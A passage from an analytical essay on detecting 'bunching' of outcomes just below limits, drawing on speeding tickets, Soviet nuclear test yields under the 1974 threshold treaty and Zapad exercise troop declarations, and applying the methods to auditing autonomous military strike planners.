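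Goncalves and Mello then used the tickets of officers whose tickets showed no heap to estimate how fast drivers had really been going. This meant they did not need to fit a polynomial across the affected range, but they had to assume that both kinds of officer ticketed similar drivers. They tested this assumption by comparing tickets from the same area and time. Both kinds of officer wrote about the same number of tickets per day, and the drivers' characteristics did little to predict which kind had stopped them. However, the records contain no stops that ended in a warning, so the officers could still have differed in which drivers they let go.

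An auditor of autonomous planners could do the same. The auditor would measure each planner's heap separately, adjusting for sector and month, and check whether some planners have none. Those planners can serve as the comparison group if they faced similar targets with similar equipment. If a planner moves to another sector and its heap moves with it, the planner or its settings are the likely cause. If the heap instead appears in the records of whichever planner takes over the old sector, the auditor should look at the targets, the crews or the officer who grants approvals.

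An army can replace a unit's planning software without changing the unit, which allows one further comparison. Dee and colleagues had to rely on staff turnover for this. They didn't know who had graded each exam, but they could see how many of the relevant teachers had stayed at a school between 2004–2006 and 2007–2009. The earlier rate of score-raising in a subject predicted the later rate with a coefficient of about 0.92 if all of those teachers had stayed, but only 0.08 if all had left. The practice seemed to depend more on the group of teachers than on the school.

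For planners, the auditor would compare units that changed version on different dates. A heap that appears in each unit when version 4.2 arrives probably comes from the code. A heap that persists in a single unit through three versions more likely comes from the unit's orders, officers or launchers. If every unit updates on the same day, the auditor can't separate the effect of the new version from the effects of anything else that happened that day.

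Some units will have larger heaps than others by chance, so the auditor should compare the spread between units with the error in each unit's estimate. The Florida study measured racial discrimination as how much more often an officer reduced the recorded speed for white drivers than for minority drivers. This measure had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points across officers, while the average error in one officer's estimate was 1.4 points. Chance alone couldn't have produced such a wide spread. If the two figures had been similar, a ranking of officers would have been mostly noise.

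The measure of discrimination is the difference between two heaps, one for each group of drivers. The published version, by Goncalves and Mello (2021), estimates that 42% of officers discriminate. An auditor could likewise compare a planner's heap for strikes near housing with its heap for strikes on open ground. If only the strikes near housing bunch at the limit, the planner may be using different scores or counting rules there, and the auditor knows which part of the software to examine.

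The Florida results suggest caution about testing each new version after only a few weeks. The 2018 draft reported that the measure from an officer's first 100 tickets closely matched the measure from all of that officer's tickets, including those 100. The online appendix to the published study, by Goncalves and Mello, instead compares the first 100 tickets with only the later ones. Officers at the 80th percentile on their first 100 tickets were on average at the 57th percentile afterwards, and officers at the 20th percentile were at the 43rd. Early results therefore predicted later behaviour, but not well enough to judge individual officers.

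One unit takes 25 days to log a hundred windows. In a sample of that size from the invented log, about 18 windows would have 18 to 20 engagements instead of the expected 12 windows, a difference that chance could easily explain. An early test can still help choose which versions to watch more closely.

### Replaying the planner's decisions

An auditor can run a planner twice on the same recorded situation, once with a limit of 20 and once with a limit of 30, keeping the targets, the weather, the munitions and everything else the same. Economists can't do this with taxpayers, because no one can live through the same year again under another tax schedule. The two runs give the auditor a separate comparison for each window, which no histogram can provide.

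The auditor first replays the log under the original limit. If the planner doesn't reproduce the logged decisions, the saved situation may be incomplete, the software version may be wrong, or the software may use random numbers that the log didn't store. In the last case, the auditor can run each window many times and compare the average results. It makes sense to change the limit only after this check.

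For example, the auditor might replay the 162 windows that stopped at exactly 20 engagements and find that, with the limit raised to 30, the planner continues in 40 of them and still stops in 122. So the limit stopped the planner in those 40, at least for the next decision. A replay compares each window with itself. A comparison of two groups would have needed thousands of windows to detect an effect of this size, because different windows contain different situations.

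To find out what the planner would have decided next, the auditor needs only the situation when it stopped. To find out how the rest of the window would have gone, the auditor also needs a simulator, because a strike that never happened has no recorded consequences. The enemy might have withdrawn after the twenty-first strike, or sent more drones. The simulator also has to supply any targets that the sensors missed because the planner had stopped searching.

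Errors in the simulator can be as large as the effect of the limit. Suppose the log has an excess of 124 windows, a simulated replay at the original limit produces an excess of 100, and a replay with the limit at 30 produces 75. An auditor who subtracted 75 from 124 would attribute 49 windows to the limit, but 24 of those come from the simulator's failure to reproduce the log. Subtracting one replay from the other cancels the errors common to both and gives an effect of 25 windows.

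Simulator errors that grow above the limit don't cancel. Such errors are likely because engineers can test the simulator against hundreds of real windows below 20 engagements but far fewer above it, and none at all if the limit is a hard cap. As a partial check, they can use the simulator to predict the log after the army next raises a limit, then compare the prediction with the actual log.

Replay can also miss the limit's influence on what the planner learned. A program that calculates the best schedule from a list of targets takes the limit as an input, so changing it changes the schedule. A planner trained by trial and error may have learned to stop at 20 because going further always brought a penalty during training. If it still stops at 20 when the auditor raises the limit, the replay will show a heap at 20 even though the limit is no longer there. The auditor could then wrongly conclude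 that the limit had no effect. Such a planner might also behave erratically past 20, in situations it never met in training, so its choices there would be poor evidence of what a planner trained without the limit would do.

To measure this influence, the engineers have to train another copy under a different limit. The results might look like this.

| Limit during training | Limit during replay | Excess at 18 to 20 engagements |
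|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 124 windows |
| 20 | 30 | 110 windows |
| 30 | 30 | 90 windows |

Raising the limit only in the replay removes 14 windows from the heap. Training the planner under the higher limit as well removes another 20, for a total of 34. An auditor with access only to the finished planner would find less than half of the effect. But 14 is the more useful figure for a commander who wants to know what will happen if the limit rises tomorrow, because the army will still be using its existing planner.

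Training involves chance, so two copies can differ even when they are trained under the same limit. The engineers should train several copies under each limit and check that copies trained under different limits differ more than copies trained under the same one. Retraining may be expensive, and it requires the original training data and settings. An outside inspector is unlikely to get these, so retraining is mainly a tool for the developer or the army's own auditors.

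## Nuclear tests and military exercises just below treaty limits

Nobody outside the Soviet Union could replay its decisions about nuclear tests or read its test records, so American seismologists had to infer the size of each explosion from ground motion thousands of kilometres away. They eventually found a cluster of tests near the treaty limit, but for years the US government used a scale that put the largest of those tests far above the limit.

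### A limit on a quantity that outsiders had to infer

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, limited underground weapons tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The limit was a hard cap, apart from provisions for unintended breaches. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) reports that the limit took effect on 31 March 1976, although the treaty did not formally enter into force until 1990.

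Neither country published the yields of most of its tests, so each estimated the other's from seismic waves. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains the usual method. It relies on P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior by compressing the rock. At each station, analysts calculate

m = log₁₀(A/T) + B,

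where A is the largest movement of the ground in the first few seconds, T is the duration of one cycle of the wave, and B corrects for distance. They average m over many stations to get the magnitude. To convert this to a yield Y in kilotons, they need explosions of known size. For large tests in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give

log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95.

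The conversion is very sensitive. Adding 0.1 to the magnitude raises the estimated yield by a third.

The formula also holds only for places with the same geology as Nevada. The rock deep beneath the American test site is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits them well. Distant stations therefore record a larger magnitude for an explosion there than for an identical one in Nevada, and analysts must subtract a correction from that magnitude before using the Nevada formula.

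Studies in the early 1970s had already shown this difference, but the US government did not accept it until 1977. According to Evernden and Marsh, the government then adopted a correction of 0.2, which was too small, since the seismological evidence pointed to between 0.35 and 0.45. The table applies their formula to two magnitudes: 5.8, the largest at Semipalatinsk just after the limit took effect, and 6.2, the largest there a few years later.

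| Correction subtracted | Estimated yield at magnitude 5.8 | Estimated yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 kilotons | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 112 kilotons | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 73 kilotons | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 55 kilotons | 173 kilotons |

With a correction of 0.2, the Soviet Union seemed to have stayed a little below the limit at first and then tested at more than twice the permitted yield. With 0.45, the early tests were far below the limit and the later ones were close to it. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that the charge of cheating relied partly on the assumption that the Soviets had tested right up to the limit from the start, in which case any later increase would have been a violation.

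The Reagan administration told Congress in March 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. In a note published with Kidder's *Militarily Significant Nuclear Explosive Yields* (1985), Jeremy Stone recounts a more elaborate theory from inside the government, that the Soviets had discovered which correction the Americans used and were exploiting the error.

### How seismologists checked the scale

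The best checks were independent of beliefs about Soviet intentions. One used surface waves, which travel along the outer part of the Earth and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared yield estimates from P waves and surface waves for 33 Soviet explosions. Without a correction, the P-wave estimates were three to four times as large as the surface-wave estimates. A correction of 0.2 still left a clear gap. The estimates agreed with a correction of about 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Union's Arctic test site, and about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

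An explosion can also distort surface waves by releasing natural stress in the surrounding rock, but travel times provided a separate check. Hot rock slows and weakens P waves, so seismologists could estimate the energy loss from the delay. This gave a correction of 0.45 for Semipalatinsk, with a stated uncertainty of 0.02.

Evernden and Marsh also used evidence about weapons. US intelligence had estimated from non-seismic sources that several new Soviet warheads had yields between 300 and 600 kilotons. A correction of 0.2 put five large tests at Novaya Zemlya at 600 to 800 kilotons, a range in which the Soviets had no known warhead, while a correction of 0.35 put them at 400 to 500 kilotons. The two countries' early test programmes also supported the larger correction, because the Soviet histogram resembled the American one only after a large correction. These arguments are weaker because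 they depend on assuming that the Soviets tested at full yield or designed weapons as the Americans did. An auditor who used such assumptions to set the scale could not use that scale to test them.

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other directly measure a nuclear test at its own site. The visitors lowered a cable into a hole beside the explosive and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it. The New York Times reported that the American team measured the Soviet test at 115 kilotons and the Soviet team measured it at 122. In 1989, Soviet scientists published the yields of several earlier tests.

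Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, used these figures to check his own scale. In *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991), he fitted a curve to explosions elsewhere in the world and adjusted it to the Shagan River area of the Semipalatinsk site. The curve closely matched the published yields of three large tests he had left out of the fit, which were 125, 140 and 165 kilotons.

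If every magnitude is too high by the same amount, a heap keeps its shape on a logarithmic scale but moves to a higher yield. The size of the correction therefore affects where a bunching audit finds a heap more than whether it finds one. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that statistical studies found that the Soviets were observing some yield limit, with a best estimate consistent with 150 kilotons. The shape of the distribution could support the claim that they had a limit, but a secret limit of 200 kilotons would have produced much the same shape, so analysts needed a calibrated scale to tell the two apart.

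The same problem would arise if an auditor recounted engagements using sensors that missed one strike in ten. Bunching at a quota of 20 would then appear at about 18, and bunching at 22, two over the quota, would appear at about 20.

### Tests that measure above the limit

Even with the right correction, random errors in the yield estimates spread a heap across the limit. The usual American estimate had an uncertainty factor of two, meaning that the true yield had a 95% chance of being between half and twice the estimate. If every test a country carried out were exactly 150 kilotons, about half of the estimates would be above 150, and some would be near 300. A statistical test for a jump in the density at 150 would find none, because the heap would be a broad hump centred on the limit.

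The Office of Technology Assessment counted about ten Soviet tests, out of more than 200 since 1974, with best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, though the exact number depended on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. The comparison is useful because the American government knew the real yields of its own tests. Kidder, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports that no American test from 1980 to 1984 exceeded 150 kilotons.

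Sykes reduced the random error by combining P waves with Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust. He also divided Shagan River into three areas and corrected each one separately, because the P-wave magnitudes varied systematically across the site. For 66 explosions above 10 kilotons, the average uncertainty factor from random error fell to 1.14.

Five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 still had estimates above the limit, at 157, 158, 162, 169 and 170 kilotons. Sykes judged all of them consistent with compliance. The largest is only 13% above the limit, and tests with known yields had shown errors of similar size. His method gave 154 kilotons for a November 1972 test with an announced yield of 165. For another test with an announced yield of 140, P waves gave 125 and Lg waves gave 153.

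An estimate can easily cross the limit when the method of measurement changes. Calculations by Sykes and colleagues that the Office of Technology Assessment printed in 1988 put the test of 27 October 1984 at 140 kilotons. Sykes's 1991 analysis, which used a different method, put the same test at 170 kilotons, the largest of the five.

The five estimates also share some of their error. Sykes thought his conversion from magnitude to yield could be wrong by a factor of up to about 1.2, which would raise or lower all the estimates together. Five results slightly above 150 kilotons are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent measurements would be, and more tests would not have reduced this shared error.

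Sykes's finding does not prove compliance, because he said that his method could not reliably detect a breach of 10% or less. He named the tests estimated at 169 and 170 kilotons as the most likely to have been small breaches. The method could detect a large breach. It gave an estimate of 193 kilotons for a test in July 1973, before the limit applied, and Sykes was confident that the yield was above 150. Soviet cooperation on calibration is some further evidence of compliance, because a better scale would also have exposed past violations.

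### Clusters at the limit and away from it

Sykes found that the yields at Shagan River between 1976 and mid-1988 clustered around 40, 88 and 138 kilotons. He attributed the cluster near 138 mainly to the limit. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (Sykes and Cifuentes, 1984) had earlier found that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons.

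The seismic data are too imprecise to show whether the Soviets kept a safety margin below the 150-kiloton limit. The cluster is centred on 138 kilotons, but a conversion error of up to a factor of 1.2 could put the centre anywhere from 115 to 166 kilotons. Nuclear devices often explode with a slightly different yield from the one their designers predict, so a cautious designer would aim below the limit, like the planner that schedules 224 minutes under a 240-minute rule.

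The limit doesn't explain the clusters near 40 and 88 kilotons. Repeated tests of similar weapon designs are a plausible cause, though Sykes does not identify the designs. The choice of site also affects the histogram. The Soviets carried out most tests below about 30 kilotons at Degelen Mountain, another part of the Semipalatinsk site, and some between 30 and 100 kilotons at Novaya Zemlya. An analyst who looked only at Shagan River could mistake the edge of that site's usual yield range for a feature of the whole programme.

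American tests were bunched in a similar way. Kidder plotted the yields of all tests in Nevada from 1980 to 1984 and found peaks near 10 and 150 kilotons. He also gives the cumulative distribution.

| Yield | Share of American tests, 1980 to 1984 |
|---|---|
| Below 1 kiloton | 5% |
| 1 to 5 kilotons | 13% |
| 5 to 20 kilotons | 44% |
| 20 to 50 kilotons | 12% |
| 50 to 150 kilotons | 26% |

Kidder worked from the real yields, so seismic error cannot have produced either peak. Evernden and Marsh link the low-yield tests to primaries, the fission devices that set off the larger second stage of a thermonuclear weapon. They infer that both countries used primaries of no more than 10 to 30 kilotons. A peak near 10 kilotons would therefore be likely even without a treaty.

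Kidder attributes part of the peak near 150 kilotons to strategic weapons that designers tested at reduced yield because their full yield would have exceeded the limit. Richard Wagner, a Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, told Congress that designers could test a primary alone or with an altered second stage and still have reasonable assurance that the weapon would work at full yield.

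These tests complied with the treaty and did reduce explosive force. The limit worked if the treaty's aim was to stop very large explosions, but it worked less well if the aim was to stop the development of more powerful warheads, because designers could continue much of that work below 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the test treaties had not prevented new types of warheads. A histogram of yields could not have shown whether the treaty achieved its aim, because the same explosion could comply with the limit and advance the weapons programme.

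### What the years before the limit can show

The record from before 1976 supports the view that the limit caused the upper cluster, because Soviet tests were not already concentrated just below 150 kilotons. According to Sykes, the Soviet Union carried out only three tests between 120 and 400 kilotons from 1970 to June 1979, all at Shagan River in 1972 and 1973. Their estimated yields were 138, 154 and 193 kilotons. He thinks at least one was for a warhead on a new missile.

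The limit applied from March 1976, but the Soviets did not test above 120 kilotons at Shagan River again until June 1979. An auditor who compared only the two years before and after the limit took effect would have found no bunching. One explanation is that the Soviets later moved their high-yield tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan, so part of the upper cluster may reflect a change of site as well as a reduction in yield.

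Before the limit, the largest cluster was at a much higher yield. In *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya, 1964-1976*, Sykes and Wiggins (1986) estimated the yields of 15 tests and found six near 500 kilotons, where there was no treaty limit. They concluded that several of the six were probably tests of warheads for missiles and other strategic systems that entered service in the late 1970s. If a later treaty had set its limit at 510 kilotons, the earlier cluster would have looked like a response to it.

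Russian publications from after 1988 complicate this explanation. Drawing on them, Khalturin and colleagues report that a single test at Novaya Zemlya often consisted of several explosions fired at once. The *Borovoye Archive for Novaya Zemlya Underground Nuclear Tests, 1967–1990* (2001) lists a test of August 1972 with a magnitude of 6.49, which corresponds to roughly 500 kilotons after a correction of 0.35. The test consisted of four explosions, and distant stations recorded their combined signal, so a total near 500 kilotons need not mean a 500-kiloton warhead.

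These years are also an imperfect counterfactual because both governments knew the limit was coming. In the 20 months between the signing of the treaty and its start date, the Soviets conducted several tests of 500 kilotons or more at Novaya Zemlya. Evernden and Marsh also found a burst of high-yield American tests just before the deadline. A comparison with those months would overstate how many large tests either country would have conducted each year without the limit.

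### Zapad and the 13,000-troop level

The notification threshold for military exercises works as a notch. Under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building rules for the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a state must give notice of an exercise involving at least 9,000 troops. At 13,000, it must also invite observers from the other states. The rules are politically binding but are not a treaty, and they set separate thresholds for tanks and other equipment.

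Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their joint exercise Zapad-2017, held in September 2017, 300 fewer than the number that would require observation. Western governments accused Russia of dividing one large exercise into several smaller ones to avoid full observation. The rules count troops in the same activity under a single operational command, which leaves room for dispute. If the Northern Fleet, airborne units and troops in Belarus train at the same time under separate commands, a state can report them separately even if they follow a common scenario.

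Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, said shortly before the exercise that more than 100,000 troops would take part. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubted that figure, and other Western estimates were much lower but still several times the declared 12,700. Part of the disagreement was about what to count. An estimate that includes every unit training in western Russia that week will be far above the declared number, even if the declaration correctly reports the troops under one command. The dispute over splitting was therefore about who commanded the units and whether their activities formed one operation. A similar problem arises when a strike log doesn't record the links between missions.

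The declared number is suspicious, but it can't support an estimate. If exercises of every size from 9,000 to 17,000 troops were equally common, a single exercise would have about a 4% chance of having 12,700 to 12,999 troops, just below the limit of 13,000. That calculation exaggerates the evidence, because critics singled out this exercise partly for its closeness to the limit. It also doesn't show whether the planners trimmed an exercise of 13,500 troops or divided one of 70,000.

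A second case adds little evidence. For Zapad-2021, Belarus declared 12,800 troops on its territory, while Russia announced up to 200,000 for the whole exercise. The Belarusian declaration resembles the earlier one, but the two are hardly independent because the same two governments made them under the same rules. They also provide no distribution from which to estimate how large the declared exercises would have been without an observation level.

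The case for splitting rested instead on evidence from outside the declarations. Before Zapad-2017, analysts pointed to Russian plans to use about 4,000 railway wagons for military transport to Belarus in 2017, far more than the year before. They also tracked unit movements and compared the dates of other Russian exercises. Each kind of evidence has gaps. For example, wagons carry equipment as well as soldiers, and exercises can overlap without being parts of one operation. But these records can show activity missing from the declared total, which a cluster of declarations cannot.

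Observers could have helped, but their access was limited. Belarus invited representatives of several nearby countries in 2017, and NATO sent experts to visitors' days. NATO objected that these visits fell short of the Vienna Document's procedures, which include briefings and opportunities to talk to soldiers. Visitors to one training ground also could not count troops elsewhere.

For Zapad-2025, held from 12 to 16 September, the declared figure fell well below the limit. Belarus first said about 13,000 people would take part. In May it said it would halve that number and move the main activities away from its western border, and it later gave a figure of about 7,000 for its territory. It also invited foreign observers, and American officers attended. On the last day, Vladimir Putin said 100,000 military personnel had taken part in the exercise overall.

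A declaration of 7,000 would not add to any bunching at 13,000, yet the gap between the figure for Belarus and Putin's total was larger than ever. Much of that gap exists because the two figures cover different areas, and Putin's total may also include people whom the Vienna Document does not count. The reduction in Belarus could reflect a wish to calm its neighbours or a shortage of Russian troops during the war in Ukraine, and the declared number alone is not enough to distinguish between these reasons.

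A bunching estimate would need the sizes of many exercises by many states. No public dataset of notified exercise sizes appears to exist, though part of one could be assembled. In the late 1980s, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbooks printed calendars of notified exercises with planned troop numbers. Such records leave out most exercises below the notification level, so under the present rules an analyst estimating the counterfactual below the 13,000 threshold would have data only from 9,000 troops up.

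The older calendars could still be valuable because the thresholds have changed. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, states had to give notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops and admit observers to those with at least 17,000. The Vienna Document of 1992 lowered these thresholds to 9,000 and 13,000. If states kept exercises small enough to avoid observers, the heap of exercises just below 17,000 troops should have moved to just below 13,000. A heap below 13,000 before 1992 would need a different explanation, because 13,000 was then the threshold for notification. The comparison still has a serious flaw, because the Cold War ended at about the same time and large exercises became much rarer regardless of the rules.
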